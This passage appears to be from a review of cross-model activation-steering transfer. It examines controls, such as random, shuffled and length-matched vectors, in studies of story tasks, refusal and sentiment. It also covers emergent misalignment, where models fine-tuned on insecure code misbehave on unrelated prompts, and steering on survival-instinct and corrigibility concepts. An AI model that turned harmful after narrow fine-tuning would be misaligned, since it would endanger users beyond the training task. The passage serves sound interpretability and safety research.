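Comparing a transferred vector with a random one shows whether the vector's direction matters, but not which part of the transferred content is responsible. Xie, Cao and colleagues tested which part is responsible in *Auditing Current-Vector Selectivity in Cross-Model Residual Transfer* (2026), using stories with two possible answers. For each story, they took the difference between the source model's activations on two versions, such as two possible endings, and mapped it into the target model. They then pointed the mapped vector toward the correct answer, scaled it to a fixed length and added it at the last token of the prompt.

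They then repeated the test with a vector from another story that had the same answer label. Both vectors contain any general push toward that label, so the difference between their effects measures how much the story's own vector helps beyond that push. The table gives this difference in log-odds of the correct answer, with 95% intervals. The mixed group contained a Gemma, a Llama and a Qwen model, and the other group two Qwen models and a third built on Qwen.

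| Task | Models | Own vector minus swapped | Accuracy, own | Accuracy, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Stories | Mixed | 1.91 (1.37 to 2.46) | 93.5% | 84.9% |
| Moral Stories | Qwen | −0.01 (−0.45 to 0.40) | – | – |
| XStoryCloze | Mixed | 0.12 (−0.05 to 0.30) | 96.6% | 96.7% |
| XStoryCloze | Qwen | 0.23 (0.08 to 0.37) | 95.1% | 95.8% |

The Qwen models' results on Moral Stories, a task about actions that follow or break social norms, are the clearest evidence that steering can work without information specific to the story. A generic vector, averaged over other stories, raised the log-odds by 1.98, and a story's own vector did no better than one from another story. In the mixed group, only the story's own vector helped, and vectors from other stories were no more accurate than using no vector (85.9%). On XStoryCloze, where the model picks the sensible ending, the differences were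 small and accuracy did not improve.

Even the large result needs careful interpretation. Xie and colleagues used the correct label to choose the sign of every vector, so someone who doesn't know the answer can't get the same gain in accuracy. They also used a rank-2 map instead of a rotation, and this map sends every vector from a given source into one plane in the target. When a story's own vector and its replacement have equal lengths, they can differ only by an angle in that plane. The angle may carry information about the story, but Xie and colleagues accept that it could also reflect how well a vector fits the target.

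A mean-difference vector is the same for every prompt by design, so the closest equivalent to an input-swapping test is to swap concepts. For example, one could transfer a survival-instinct vector computed from multiple-choice questions and measure its effect on multiple-choice questions about corrigibility. If it works as well as the corrigibility vector, the transfer has probably carried over something about the format of the questions.

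### When random vectors work too

*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) reports a transfer that looked successful until it was compared with controls. Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model fine-tuned on a narrow harmful task to misbehave on unrelated prompts. Syed fine-tuned four models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral families, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, on about 6,000 examples of insecure code. The steering vector was the mean activation at the last layer after fine-tuning minus the mean before it. Syed measured how many of 115 responses contained unwanted code. This measure is narrow because a model could stop inserting code and still give harmful advice.

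Subtracting the native vector removed code from between 21 and 51 responses, depending on the model. Vectors transferred by ridge maps removed it from between 13 and 46 responses in 6 of the 12 ordered model pairs, and from at most one response in the rest. Syed then tried control vectors of the same length as the tested vector: a random vector, a vector perpendicular to the tested one, and a vector from the wrong layer or source model. Syed did not count the effect as specific if any control reduced code at least half as much as the tested vector did.

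Three of the four native vectors passed every control. Gemma's vector failed when compared with one random vector but passed with three others. None of the six effective transfers passed every control. Random vectors were at least half as effective as the transferred vector in all six cases. Perpendicular vectors reached that level in five cases, as did vectors from the wrong source. Syed concludes that the transferred vectors work by generally disrupting the target model.

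A difference in length could explain this result, although Syed does not discuss it. In Llama, random vectors with the same length as the native vector removed code from at most 2 responses, while those with the same length as the vector transferred from Qwen removed it from at least 23. The target and layer were the same, so the transferred vector must have shifted the activations much further than the native one. A ridge map can change a vector's length, and adding a long enough vector in almost any direction will disrupt a model. Repeating the test with the vectors scaled to cause equal side effects would show whether a shorter transferred vector has a specific effect.

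Armstrong and colleagues set the length of each vector relative to the target's typical activations, and their controls gave very different results than Syed's. Across 100 pairs of models, random vectors and random source vectors sent through the ridge map each had at most 1% of the native refusal effect. Linear maps can therefore transfer a specific effect between model families. The studies also transferred different behaviours, and Syed had less fitting data, with only 115 prompts.

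Syed also fine-tuned Qwen on secure code to check that the vector reflected the insecure content and not fine-tuning in general. The resulting vector did not separate the two sets of activations (effect size 0.0). An effect of exactly zero is surprising because fine-tuning on almost any text shifts activations a little, so it would be worth confirming that the fine-tuned weights were active in that run.

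### Cosine similarity and causal effect

A simpler test than steering is to report the cosine between the transferred and native vectors. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested how well cosines predict steering effects within single models. It computed vectors for seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and refusal, in four models. It then steered with the vector for one behaviour and measured the change in another, at seven depths and with an added vector a fifth as long as a typical activation.

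Over 1,176 measurements, the rank correlation between the cosine of the two vectors and the effect was 0.29. When Raj ignored signs and compared only sizes, the correlation fell to 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. The cosine therefore predicts the sign of an effect only weakly and barely predicts its size. A transferred vector with a cosine of 0.95 to the native one is a more favourable case than two vectors for different behaviours, but the bound on retention derived earlier still allows large errors.

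Cosines can also be misleading between models. The sentiment vectors that Sadeghi and Becker transferred to Gemma from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's native vector, but kept 0.72 and 0.70 of its steering effect. Gemma's mean difference barely separates positive from negative reviews (AUROC 0.63), so most of its length probably lies in directions mostly unrelated to sentiment. The transferred vectors apparently lacked that part.

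Raj also shows that a vector can pass strict controls and still have unwanted effects. The native vectors raised the intended behaviour by 12.4 percentage points on average. Three kinds of control vector had almost no effect: random vectors of the same length, random vectors with the same side effect on unrelated prompts, and vectors computed after randomly swapping the labels within contrast pairs. But steering lowered accuracy on maths problems by 10 points on average, even when it kept losses on three standard benchmarks within about 3 points. The hallucination vector worked in both directions on multiple-choice questions, but in free text, adding it and subtracting it both raised the hallucination score slightly.

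### Controls for a claim of transfer

No single control rules out every false success. The table lists the main ones and the error that each would catch.

| Control | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Native vector, with a minimum effect set in advance | Dividing by an effect close to zero, or testing a behaviour the target lacks |
| Source vector copied without a map, if the widths match | Crediting the map when the models already share coordinates |
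| Random vector of the same length | An effect that almost any push would have |
| Random source vector sent through the same map | A map that turns any vector into an effective push |
| Map fitted on fully shuffled pairs | Success that requires no correspondence between inputs |
| Map fitted on pairs shuffled within each class | A map that matches only the two classes |
| Transferred vector for another concept, from texts in the same format | A general push toward a certain kind of answer |
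| Direction found in the target from the fitting texts alone | Crediting the source for what the target's own activations reveal |
| Comparison at an equal side effect on unrelated text | Mistaking a stronger push for a better vector |
| Full range of strengths, with any choice made on separate data | Picking a lucky result, or a retention that holds at only one strength |
| The same vector with its sign reversed | A disturbance that has no consistent direction |
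| Fluency checks and open-ended questions | Counting ruined text or a shifted answer letter as success |
| Rotation and ridge map fitted on the same data | Blaming the models for the limits of one kind of map |
| Error bars that treat models, not pairs, as the independent units | False precision from pairs that share a model |

The refusal transfers to recurrent models showed that the two kinds of shuffling are not interchangeable. Random vectors also need to match the size of the steering vector that the researchers actually added, after any rescaling by the map.

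Most of these controls need little compute. A shuffled rotation reuses the saved activations and needs only one more SVD, and reversing a vector needs no new fit. Most of the compute goes to running the target model at several steering strengths for each vector. Researchers can reduce this by first comparing all the vectors on a short measure, such as the log-odds of two answers, and then generating full responses only for the native vector, the transferred vector and the strongest control.
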